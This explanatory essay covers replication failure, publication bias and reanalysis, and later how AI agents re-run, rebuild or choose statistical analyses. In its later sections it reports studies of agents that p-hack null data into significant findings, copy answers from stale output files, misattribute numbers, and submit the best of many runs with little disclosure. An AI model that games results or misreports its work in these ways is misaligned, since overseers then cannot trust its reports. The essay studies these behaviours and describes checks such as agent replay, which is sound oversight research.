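The example also falls short of its 90% target, and Vu traces most of the shortfall to how replicators usually choose their sample size. They pick a sample that would give 90% power if the original estimate were exactly right. If z is the original estimate divided by its standard error, the new sample is (3.24/z)² times the size of the original one.

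Suppose the true effect is 2.5 standard errors, as before. One laboratory overestimates it at 3.0 and another underestimates it at 2.0, so their average is correct. The replication of the first study uses 1.17 times the original sample size, which gives 77% power against the true effect. The replication of the second uses 2.6 times the original size and has 98% power. The average power is 87.5%, below the target. Because power cannot exceed 100%, underestimating the effect adds little to it, while overestimating the effect can reduce it a lot.

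Replications fall further short of their intended success rate when the original studies had low power. Vu calculates that if those studies had 33% power, about half of the replications designed for 90% power will succeed, even if no results are hidden, no one searches for significant results, and the true effect is the same in every setting.

Vu then asked how much of the real shortfall this explains. He estimated the range of true effects and standard errors in each field from the original studies alone, simulated replications at the projects' planned power, and compared the simulated results with the projects' actual results.

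| Field | Replication rate, predicted | Replication rate, observed | Replication effect as a share of the original, predicted | Replication effect as a share of the original, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | 60% | 61% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Social science experiments (first stage) | 54% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Psychology | 55% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The psychology figures cover the 73 studies whose statistics fitted the model. Power calculations account for about two thirds of the gap between psychology's 92% target and its observed rate. The rest needs another explanation, such as researchers searching for significant results or effects that differ between settings.

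In economics the match looks perfect, but it is weak evidence for the simple model because the prediction has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The data would fit a true expected rate anywhere from the mid-30s to the mid-80s in percent. Vu warns that failing to reject the simple model does not show that the other factors are absent.

### Trying the same hypothesis again

Hiding null results lowers the replication rate if the sender uses the secrecy to test the same hypothesis again. In the example of Sekeres's editor, half of the hypotheses are true, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose the same rates apply to each replication.

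If senders test each hypothesis once, 94% of the significant results come from true hypotheses, so the editor's correct belief was 94%. The expected replication rate is then 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 5%, or about 76%.

If senders test each hypothesis up to 20 times on fresh data and publish the first significant result, the share of published results that are true falls to 61%, as it did for the editor. The expected replication rate falls to 0.61 × 80% + 0.39 × 5%, or 51%. If a replication also has to match the original direction, a false positive replicates only 2.5% of the time, and the expected replication rate is 75% without repeated testing and 50% with it.

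Vu's theorem still holds, because repetition has changed which hypotheses produce the significant results. If the senders ran all 20 tests and published every significant result, a true hypothesis would yield an average of 16 papers and a false one an average of one. A single test gives the same 16 to 1 ratio, so the replication rate would again be 76%. The harm comes from stopping at the first success, because a true hypothesis usually produces its one paper on the first or second try, while a false one gets up to 20 chances to produce one.

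### How many hypotheses were true to begin with

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, an article in *eLife*, argues that repeated testing matters less than the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If researchers in a field mostly test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, as when they screen thousands of compounds for a new drug, many of their significant results will be false positives even if they all follow good research practice.

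The article models four questionable practices: repeating a study until one version succeeds (as in the example above), leaving outcome measures unreported, checking the data repeatedly while collecting them, and trying different rules for removing outliers. All four raise the false-positive rate, but they also give true effects more chances to be detected, and this gain in power offsets part of the damage.

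The article's formula for the replication rate is the one used in the worked example. Applying it to studies repeated up to eight times, with 90% power in the replications, gives these results:

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Power of each original test | Replication rate, one try | Replication rate, up to eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 73% | 66% |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 69% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
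| 10% | 80% | 59% | 26% |

With weak tests, the base rate matters far more than the repetition. Reducing the share of tested effects that are true from 50% to 10% lowers the rate by 42 percentage points, while allowing eight tries lowers it by seven or eight. With strong tests, the extra tries lower the rate much more, by over half in the last row, because a true effect is likely to be detected the first time and gains little from another chance. The article notes this exception for fields where true effects are rare but easy to detect.

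Its conclusion also depends on the limit of eight tries. The article argues that eight is a reasonable upper bound, though it describes the true extent of the practice as controversial. The limit seems fair for experiments that need a new group of volunteers each time, but it is not reasonable for a sender whose trials cost almost nothing. In the first row of the table, 100 tries would cut the rate from 73% to 48%.

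The article also points out that few fields consist entirely of researchers who repeat studies this way. If only one in ten does, the effect on the field's replication rate is about a tenth of the figures above. But this describes a field's average, and someone who has to act on one researcher's report needs to know what that researcher did.

### Different causes, the same replication rate

A replication rate of about 50% can arise in several ways:

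| What happened | True hypotheses among the significant results | Expected replication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of hypotheses true, 80% power, up to 20 hidden tries | 61% | 51% |
| 9% of hypotheses true, 80% power, one honest try | 61% | 51% |
| All hypotheses true, 33% power, one honest try, replications sized for 90% power | 100% | about 50% |

The 9% was chosen to match the first row's replication rate, but the two rows match in other ways too. A sender who stops at the first success reports an estimate that looks exactly like one from an honest single test that succeeded. In both rows 61% of the published findings are true, and their effects are equally large. The p-values, the replication estimates and the shrinkage therefore follow the same pattern in both, so no number of replications of the published findings could distinguish the two fields.

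The agent that reported the best of 20 seeds was easier to catch than a sender who stops at the first acceptable result. Each extra run inflated the agent's number further, whereas the sender's number isn't inflated further by the runs it took to get there.

Replication rates therefore cannot settle the base-rate argument. The *eLife* article cites estimates that about 10% of tested hypotheses are true in several fields, but some of those estimates were calculated from replication results. If such a calculation assumes that researchers tried each hypothesis only once, it will treat the effect of hidden tries as evidence that true hypotheses are rare.

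Telling the two rows apart requires knowing how many tests the senders ran, or having evidence about the hypotheses from outside the published results. An AI system's overseer may be able to count the tests from a complete log of the system's runs.

It is also common to make the opposite error and infer p-hacking (searching among tests or analyses for a significant result) from a high failure rate alone. Transparent Replications, a project that replicates published studies, found little sign of p-hacking in its first 12 replications. It contrasted this with the older large projects, where it put the failure rate at roughly 40% to 60% and attributed many of the failures, perhaps the vast majority, to p-hacking. That may be right, but weak original studies or hypotheses that were unlikely to be true would also produce a high failure rate.

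### Estimating selection from pairs of results

Researchers can still detect selection in replication data if they look at more than the success rate. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, compare each original result with its replication and look for asymmetry between the two.

If researchers run 400 studies, each with a 50% chance of a significant result, and then repeat each one in the same way, on average 100 will be significant both times, 100 only the first time, 100 only the second time, and 100 neither time. The second and third groups are the same size on average because the two runs differ only in their order.

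Now suppose journals publish every significant first result but only a tenth of the insignificant ones. Among the published studies, 100 are significant only in the original and 10 only in the replication. The ratio, ten to one, shows how much more likely a significant result was to be published. Unlike the replication rate, this ratio doesn't depend on the mix of true effects. The method needs some insignificant originals in the sample, and it assumes that the original and the replication measure the same true effect. Real replications usually have larger samples than the originals, and Andrews and Kasy adjust for that.

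The 2017 version of the paper applied the method to the economics and psychology replication projects. In economics, significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In psychology, they were over 100 times as likely to be published as results with a p-value above 0.10, and about five times as likely as results with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

These ratios measure the chance that a result was both published and picked for replication. Camerer's team chose to replicate significant findings, so part of the economics ratio reflects that choice. Andrews and Kasy treat the decisions of researchers and journals as one, so the ratios do not show whether researchers or journals held back the missing results.

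As a check, they also estimated selection from the original studies alone. Without selection, small studies should give the same average effect as large ones, only with more scatter. If small studies report larger effects, it is probably because their smaller estimates were not significant and were not published. This method gives ratios of about 26 in economics and 59 in psychology. It assumes that researchers do not choose larger samples when they expect smaller effects, which is doubtful because power calculations lead them to do so. Still, the methods broadly agree, which is some reassurance.

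Readers can use the ratio to correct published estimates. In psychology, 62 of the 73 original confidence intervals excluded zero, but only 28 did after correction. In economics, the number fell from 16 of 18 to 6. The correction is largest for results close to the significance threshold and almost zero for those with a z above 4.

The method shares a limit with the replication rate. Andrews and Kasy show that if the chance of publication depends on the true effect as well as on the estimate, they cannot tell from their data whether a kind of hypothesis is rare but usually published or common but rarely published. This happens in the 20-try example, where a true hypothesis is published almost every time and a false one only 64% of the time.

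Another SCORE result points to selection. In 200 of the papers, Tyner and colleagues recorded every claim, significant or not, and 89.6% of the 3,066 claims were significant. If researchers had reported every test they ran, about 89% of their hypotheses would have to be true to produce that figure even with perfect power, and more with lower power. False positives would then make up less than 1% of the significant results, and the original studies would have had enough power for their estimates to be close to the truth. Nearly all of the replications should therefore have succeeded, but only about half did.

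So either many insignificant results are missing from those papers, or the effects differed a great deal between the original studies and the replications. If results are missing, the argument does not show whether journals rejected them, researchers never wrote them up, or researchers repeated their attempts until they got a significant result.

### Real differences between settings

A replication can also fail because the effect is real but depends on who takes part, where and when. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could keep Obama, switch to the current US president, or use the leader of the participants' own country. Which of these tests the same claim depends on which feature of the stimulus matters.

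Some of the SCORE results suggest that such differences exist. For 8.8% of the claims, the replication was significant in the opposite direction, compared with the 2.5% expected when there is no effect. Some of these are probably small real effects whose direction the original study got wrong by chance and a larger sample then revealed. Others may be effects that reverse from one setting to another. Selection alone cannot turn a positive true effect into a negative one.

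About half of the replications also fell outside the range that chance error in the two studies would allow, when only 5% should have. Something besides chance therefore separated the originals from the replications. Selection could have inflated the original estimates, a change of setting could have altered the true effects, or both.

The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 where teams collected new data, and from 0.13 to 0.10 where they used existing data. The steeper fall with new data could come from the change of participants and date, but it could also come from heavier selection in psychology and business, where most of the new data were collected. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how much selection contributed. By statistical significance, the two groups replicated at similar rates, 48% of papers with new data and 51% with existing data.

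Critics of the 2015 psychology project argued that some of its protocols differed substantially from the original ones. Andrews and Kasy therefore repeated their analysis with only the replications whose protocols the original authors had approved beforehand. Their estimate of selection was smaller but roughly similar, so differences in method might explain part of the asymmetry but probably not most of it. Even with an approved protocol, participants may respond differently from the original ones.

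The most direct way to measure differences between settings is to run one protocol in many places at once. If the results vary more than chance would explain, the effect depends on the setting. Selection cannot cause that variation, because every laboratory reports its result. Tyner and colleagues ran several replications with a shared protocol for only three of their 274 claims, too few to separate the effects of selection from those of setting across the project.

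## Re-running the original data and code

When a replication fails, the new participants or the new setting may be the reason. Re-execution and reanalysis rule out that explanation because they use the original data. They are also much cheaper, since nobody has to recruit patients or repeat an experiment.

Re-execution checks whether the code produces the numbers in the report. It catches invented numbers, missing files and copying slips, such as a regression coefficient printed as −0.21 when the code gives 0.21. It catches coding errors only if they stop the code or make its output differ from the report. If a researcher merged two datasets wrongly, the same code will merge them wrongly again and return the published number, so someone has to read the code to find the mistake. Re-execution can't detect invented data either, because the code runs on them just as it would on real data.

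Reanalysis can catch a result that depends on one favourable specification. Suppose a sender runs 20 defensible analyses of one dataset and reports the largest estimate. Each estimate combines the true effect, the luck of the data (which all 20 share) and the influence of its own analysis choices. If an independent analyst draws another specification from the same set, the receiver can subtract one estimate from the other to cancel the shared luck. If the influence of the choices follows a bell curve, the problem is then the same as detecting the best of 20 seeds. One reanalysis therefore flags the report 34% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the average of five flags it about half the time.

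Every reanalysis uses the same data, so a fluke in that data can survive any number of them. Likewise, if a researcher ran 20 experiments and published one, every reasonable analysis of the published dataset may agree, because the researcher selected among datasets, not among analyses.

### Reproducing published numbers

The SCORE programme, which replicated 274 claims on new data, also tested whether published numbers follow from the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers from the same 62 journals and years (2009 to 2018). They searched each article, its supplements and any linked repository for data and code, and counted material that authors supplied on request.

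*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that data were available for 24% of papers. The share was 54% in political science and 39% in economics, but about 15% in the other fields. The team obtained both data and code for 122 papers, so an ordinary reader could have re-run the analysis in about one paper in five.

Analysts then tried to reproduce claims from 143 papers. For some, they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as censuses. They rated a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the article, and as approximately reproduced if the effects came within 15% and the p-values within 0.05. They precisely reproduced 54% of papers and at least approximately reproduced 74%. Papers with several claims could count as partial successes.

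The result depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with. The accepted manuscript, which covers 145 papers, gives this breakdown:

| What the analysts had | Papers tested | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 40 | 11% | 38% |

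The published figures for the top row are slightly higher, at 77% and 91%.

The bottom row is weak evidence about the original papers. An analyst who rebuilds a dataset from census files has to guess at dozens of small decisions, and one different guess can shift the answer even if the published number is right. A mismatch in the top row is much more worrying because the analysts had everything the authors chose to share. But authors who share their materials may be more careful than those who don't.

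Results from more recent papers were reproduced more often overall, mainly because more of their authors had shared data. Among the papers that analysts could test, Miske and colleagues found no significant relationship between year of publication and successful reproduction.

In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) re-ran analyses from 110 articles in leading journals in the two fields. They could reproduce more than 85% of the claims, compared with 74% in SCORE. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that the 110 articles date from 2022 and 2023, after many journals had begun to require data and code. The success rate was already about 90% for SCORE papers that had shared both, so the difference between the two projects is not good evidence that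 social science has improved.

### Letting other analysts choose

In the second SCORE study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took a stratified random sample of 100 papers and one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each claim, using the original data and a method of their choice. Other researchers then judged whether the methods were statistically appropriate, since a badly chosen method can by itself produce a different result.

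The analysts' estimates often differed from the published ones. The study measured the gap in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions matched more often, with 74% of reanalyses agreeing with the original paper, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% finding the opposite.

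These percentages measure how far apart the estimates are. We can't use them to measure selection, because honest analysts who disagree about method will also produce estimates that are far apart. If the original authors picked their most favourable specification, the reanalyses should mostly produce lower estimates than the original.

In robustness checks by Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, the median effect was 99% of the published one. If the typical specification gave an effect of 10, specifications varied with a standard deviation of 2, and authors reported the largest of 20 estimates, they would report 13.7 on average. A typical reanalysis would then recover only 73% of the published effect. Habitually picking the largest estimate on this scale therefore looks unlikely in their sample.

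The figure is weaker evidence if the checks changed one choice at a time, as robustness tests commonly do, because the rest of a favourable combination of choices would stay in place and keep most of its advantage. Who does the checking may also matter, since Brodeur and colleagues found lower robustness when the reanalysts had more research experience. Experienced analysts may be better at finding the choice on which a result depends, or they may apply stricter standards.

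In the same checks, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. A loss of 28% can occur without any p-hacking, because a sample of significant results includes many near the threshold, and these lose significance easily. For example, if an estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the alternative specifications are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.8 standard errors, a quarter of them will fall below the 1.96 needed for significance.

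Aczel and colleagues conclude that readers should not assume that an article's single analysis is robust, and recommend that researchers find ways to explore and report this uncertainty. This advice applies whether the original analyst was selective or just chose one of many reasonable analyses.

### Checking before publication

SCORE began in 2019, after every paper in its sample had been published, and by then some authors may have lost their files or moved to other work. A journal can make the same check while the author still has the data and needs the editor's approval.

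The Institute for Replication organises researchers to check published social science. According to *Read the Paper, Write the Code* by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, its reviewers examine the replication package (the data, code and instructions that the authors deposit), run the code step by step, discuss problems with the authors, and write a report that classifies the paper. The data editor's team at the *Economic Journal* also vets replication packages and verifies that they produce the numbers in the article.

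In SCORE, analysts could reproduce the published result by running the code almost as supplied for only 63% of the papers that came with both data and code. The others needed repairs to the code or did not reproduce at all. A journal that had tested those packages before publication would probably have sent more than a third of them back.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study across ten top economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editor of the American Economic Association, which publishes several of those journals. At $750 each, checking a hundred articles a year is a modest expense for a journal, but checking thousands of reports from an AI system would be a much larger one for an overseer. It therefore matters a good deal whether another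 AI system can do the checking.

### AI agents that run existing code

AI agents have become good at re-running a paper's code on its original data. CORE-Bench tests this with tasks built from research papers whose code is known to run. In the hardest version, the agent gets the data, the code and a README file, and must work out how to install the software, run everything and answer questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues studied this version in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), after the best agents had come close to a perfect score.

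Reading the agents' logs revealed 15 errors in the benchmark's tasks, including wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. For instance, an agent could copy the answer from an output file left over from an earlier run without running anything. An overseer who gives an agent a folder of code to re-run should therefore delete the old results first, or the agent may report that it reproduced a number it only read.

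Nadgir and colleagues fixed these problems and added new tasks. The best agent then solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38. Performance still depended on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51% in another. An overseer who tests a checker in one scaffold should not assume it will do as well in another.

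AI was much worse at this in 2024, when Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. They assigned each team one of 12 published social science studies and gave the team seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run robustness checks. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the "AI-led" teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not look at the article, code or data themselves. The human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91%, and the AI-led teams 37%.

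The two studies used different papers and different ways of working, so the rise from 37% to nearly 100% does not cleanly measure progress. In the AI-led teams, people passed messages to a chatbot, whereas agents can now run the code, read the error and try again on their own. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

Agents also help people who do this work. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment with 20 machine learning and social science papers. People took less than half as long with an agent as without one. A fifth of the unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished, so the true difference is probably larger.

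### Agents that rebuild an analysis from the paper

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the harder task of writing the analysis code from scratch. A language model first extracted the methods from each paper, along with empty copies of its results tables. The agent saw these and the data, but not the paper, its results or its code. It then wrote a program to fill in each table, and the researchers compared the numbers with the paper's cell by cell. They hid the results because, in early versions of the system, agents that could see them often copied them.

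The test covered 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. The best agent got the sign of the coefficient right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". Over 80% of its coefficients fell inside the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% came within 2% of the published value. The agent took 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper.

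Those percentages leave out the coefficients the agent failed to produce, about 19% of the total. If those coefficients count as misses, the best agent got the right sign for about 74% of all coefficients.

Since people had already confirmed these papers, a coefficient that fails to match is almost always a false alarm. Even with the best agent, an overseer who flagged every coefficient outside the original confidence interval would wrongly flag nearly a fifth of them. The overseer could lower that rate by running the agent several times. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers, the average accuracy of each table was fairly stable, but about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs.

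Most of the mismatches had an identifiable cause, and the largest group came from the papers themselves. One paper didn't state how its data coded political parties, so one agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200. Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to assign these causes, and some of the agents under test ran on the same model, so the split between mismatches caused by papers and those caused by agents is only approximate.

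A rebuild from the written methods that fails to match the reported number is still useful to a receiver, because it tests whether the analysis described in the report produces that number. Re-execution shows only that some code does. If a sender dropped observations in the code without reporting it, re-execution would reproduce the number, but a rebuild would probably give a different one, and the receiver could then ask why.

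### The errors that agents miss

Running code is easier than finding errors in it. In the 2024 experiment, human-only teams found an average of 1.7 major errors per paper, meaning errors that could affect its claims. AI-assisted teams found 0.7 and AI-led teams found 0.2. For minor errors, the differences between teams were small enough to be due to chance.

Compared with the human-only teams, the AI-led teams found significantly fewer errors in the regressions, such as control variables that did not match the article's description, and fewer cases where the article misreported the code's output. Finding these errors requires comparing the text with the code. The gap was smaller, and not significant, for errors in preparing the data. The AI-led teams' main problem was overlooking errors, and they didn't raise significantly more false alarms than the other teams.

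The average team overlooked about 85% of the known errors in its paper, and the share was 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only ones. Teams had only seven hours to audit an unfamiliar study, and participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did. Still, if a single team finds no errors in the code, that is weak evidence that there are none.

Surprisingly, ChatGPT seemed to make human checkers worse at finding major errors, possibly because people who delegate reading the code see less of it themselves. In focus groups afterwards, participants said that finding subtle errors still required human expertise, though by then they knew the experiment's results.

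Today's agents may do much better, but neither CORE-Bench nor the test by Kohler and colleagues can show this, because both use papers whose results people had already reproduced. They measure how often a checker passes good work. To measure how well agents detect errors, researchers would have to plant errors in the code, or use papers with known errors as the 2024 experiment did, and count how many the agents find.

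### Should such checks decide which research counts?

As checks become easier to run, journals will be tempted to use them to sort papers. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues against this in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026). She separates integrity filtering, which establishes whether a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which tries to judge its scientific value. She is content for AI to do the first, which includes re-running code, checking for plagiarism and searching for fake citations. A paper fails a basic requirement if its numbers do not follow from its own data and code, but passing shows only that it meets that requirement.

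She objects to treating robustness as a measure of quality. In a multiverse analysis, an analyst runs every reasonable specification and reports the share that gives a significant result. A share of 80% does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true, though readers will be inclined to take it that way. Specifications are not random draws. Someone chose which to include, experts disagree about that choice, and some specifications answer a slightly different question from the others. A false result can also hold up under every specification. If test data leaked into a model's training, the model may outperform the models it is compared with however the analyst varies the comparison.

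Agents can make this mistake on their own. In an earlier blog post, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Hullman describes asking the agent Claude Code to reproduce the results of one of her own studies and then vary the analysis. It did the work far faster than she could have, but it summarised the variations by counting how many were significant, which specialists warn against.

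She also worries that authors will shift their effort from things that are hard to check, such as better theory, to whatever the checks measure. They may have to produce far more of the same checks too. She cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which easier analysis with AI raises the number of robustness checks a paper needs from about 50 to about 7,000 to keep the rate of false findings the same. Few reviewers could make sense of that many.

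Defenders of these tools usually reply that the AI will only raise flags and a human reviewer will decide what they mean. Hullman answers that people tend to rely too much on such flags, especially when short of time, and that reviewers are unlikely to work out what a flag implies if the developers can't explain it.

I find this convincing for a journal that wants to rank papers by merit.

The argument has less force when the receiver only wants to know whether the reported estimate is unusually favourable among those the sender could have reported. The receiver then needs only a fair set of alternatives and a measure of how much more favourable the reported estimate is, so the share of significant specifications does not have to be a probability of truth. Hullman asks developers to name the hidden fact that a signal should reveal and the decision it should inform, and a check for selection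 can meet that standard.

Part of her objection still applies, because someone has to choose the alternatives, and the most extreme estimate sometimes comes from the best-justified analysis. So when a report is flagged, it is better to ask the sender for its reasoning and full record of runs than to reject the report.

The SCORE results also support her warning against relying on any one check. The Center for Open Science reports that Abatayo and colleagues combined the programme's measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability and found only weak relationships between them. A paper whose code runs perfectly may still depend on a fragile specification or fail to replicate with new data.

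## Re-running the AI agent that chose the analysis

Agent replay re-runs the agent's choice of analysis, so it can show why the agent made that choice. Re-execution, which checks the agent's final code, and reanalysis, which compares the agent's result with other defensible specifications, do not show this.

### How often agents select

Gunsilius and colleagues tested four agents on 100 simulated randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes at two follow-up dates. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", encouraged it to explore, and asked it to discuss the alternatives. The documentation fixed the type of regression, but the agent chose the outcome, the date, the group of participants and the control variables.

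| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Significant reports whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

The last two columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result. A single test chosen in advance would have come out significant in 5% of such trials. The two Claude models disclosed problems with their findings more often than the others did, and over half of their significant reports opened by stating that the finding failed a check, such as a correction for the number of tests. But no agent reported the corrected p-value as its main result.

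Asking an agent for a compelling finding affects its results. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions on data from four published papers. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, work of this kind found that explicit prompting could push agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary instructions or a hint about the expected direction had only modest effects.

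*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* varied only the beliefs that the prompt assigned to the agent. On one question, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, 20 agents received a short description of a pro-immigration view and 20 received an anti-immigration one. All had instructions to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and picked one to report. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

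According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. An anti-immigration agent took a negative association as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls. Both reactions are defensible, and 86% of the reports on this question and three others passed another AI model's review for major errors.

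That result is already out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found much the same gap. The gap vanished with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and none of their agents reported a significant result in its persona's direction. Yet GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in 98% of the empty trials. If an agent passes a test for one kind of selection, an overseer should not assume it would pass tests for the others.

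Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other that there is no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 extra units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found an estimate near zero, with a p-value of 0.855. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent's confidence interval, converted to the same scale, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and so includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent reached its goal by selecting an analysis too imprecise to detect the link, rather than by finding evidence against it.

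### Invented, misattributed and selected numbers

Agents also report wrong numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that agents had written for the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, where only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity audit by a language model. The researchers took 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources in the agents' files. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, though commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

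Searching the agent's output for a reported number is an almost useless check for misattribution, because it accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the words around a number point to the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a failure to certify is a reason to look further, not a sign of misconduct.

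Re-execution can catch invented and misattributed numbers if the overseer runs the code for the experiment that the report names. A number selected from many runs passes this check because it comes from that experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case from another benchmark, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

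### How agent replay works

Agent replay estimates how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. After the agent has finished, Gunsilius and colleagues ask it to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it used, without revising anything, and they keep its code.

The overseer then draws many random subsamples of the data, say 200 of the 2,000 participants at a time, and runs the saved code on each. This takes little compute. A subsample is favourable if the analysis gives a p-value no larger than the reported one, and unfavourable otherwise.

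Next, the overseer resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with one subsample in place of the data. The agent explores the subsample and chooses an analysis with no memory of the earlier run, and the overseer records whether it picks the same one as before. The overseer repeats this in both groups. If the agent picks the original analysis equally often in each, its choice was not influenced by how good the result looked.

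The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Call the reported p-value u. If the agent had fixed its analysis in advance and no effect existed, the chance of a p-value of u or less would be u. The receiver needs that chance given that the agent chose this analysis:

Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) ÷ Pr(chosen).

The first term on the right is u. The rest is the selection multiplier, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks at least this favourable, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times this multiplier.

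Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02. It picks the same analysis on 24.2% of favourable datasets and on 10% of all datasets. The multiplier is the ratio of these rates, 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.02 × 2.42, or about 0.048. The result is still significant, but just below the 0.05 threshold.

The overseer decides how many replays to run in each group, so it cannot read the overall frequency off the replays. Instead, it weights each group's frequency by how common that group would be if there were no effect. The overall frequency is u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀, where a₁ and a₀ are the frequencies in the favourable and unfavourable groups and u is the share of the favourable group if there were no effect.

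We can check the formula on the sender who tries 20 tests of effects that do not exist. Suppose an agent always reports the smallest of the 20 p-values, and this time it is 0.05. Any given test is reported 5% of the time overall, but 64% of the time when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The multiplier is the ratio of these, 12.8, so the corrected p-value is 0.64. This matches the chance of a false positive that a receiver would calculate from knowing that there were 20 tests, but replay doesn't require knowing the number of tests.

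### What the method assumes

The method requires a p-value that is valid for an analysis fixed in advance, and data made up of independent units that the overseer can sample. If people come in clusters, such as countries, each subsample keeps whole clusters together. The method does not currently cover time series or spatial data.

The overseer draws each subsample without replacement, because an agent might notice duplicate rows and behave differently. The subsamples are also much smaller than the full dataset, because a large subsample would tend to lead the agent to the same choice it made on the full data.

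However, the agent may notice a rival effect among 2,000 people but miss it in a subsample of 200, and it would then choose differently for reasons unrelated to the reported analysis. The method depends on the multiplier being about the same at both sizes, or at least no larger in the full data. If it is larger in the full data, more replays do not help.

Gunsilius and colleagues call another assumption "trust your agent". The agent must describe its analysis accurately, write code that does what the description says, and judge correctly whether two descriptions match. This is the hardest assumption to accept, given the evidence on misattributed numbers. The overseer can rely on it less by running the saved code on the full data before re-running the agent, which would show whether the reported p-value came from some other run. The overseer can also use a stronger model to compare the descriptions,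 as the researchers did in one of their applications.

### What the simulations found

In the simulations, a result counts as significant after replay only if the upper 95% confidence limit of its corrected p-value is below 0.05. Using the upper limit allows for chance variation from the finite number of replays. The agent is GPT-6-Luna throughout.

| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Significant after replay | Test fixed in advance |
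|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Data from three published studies, with a sham treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
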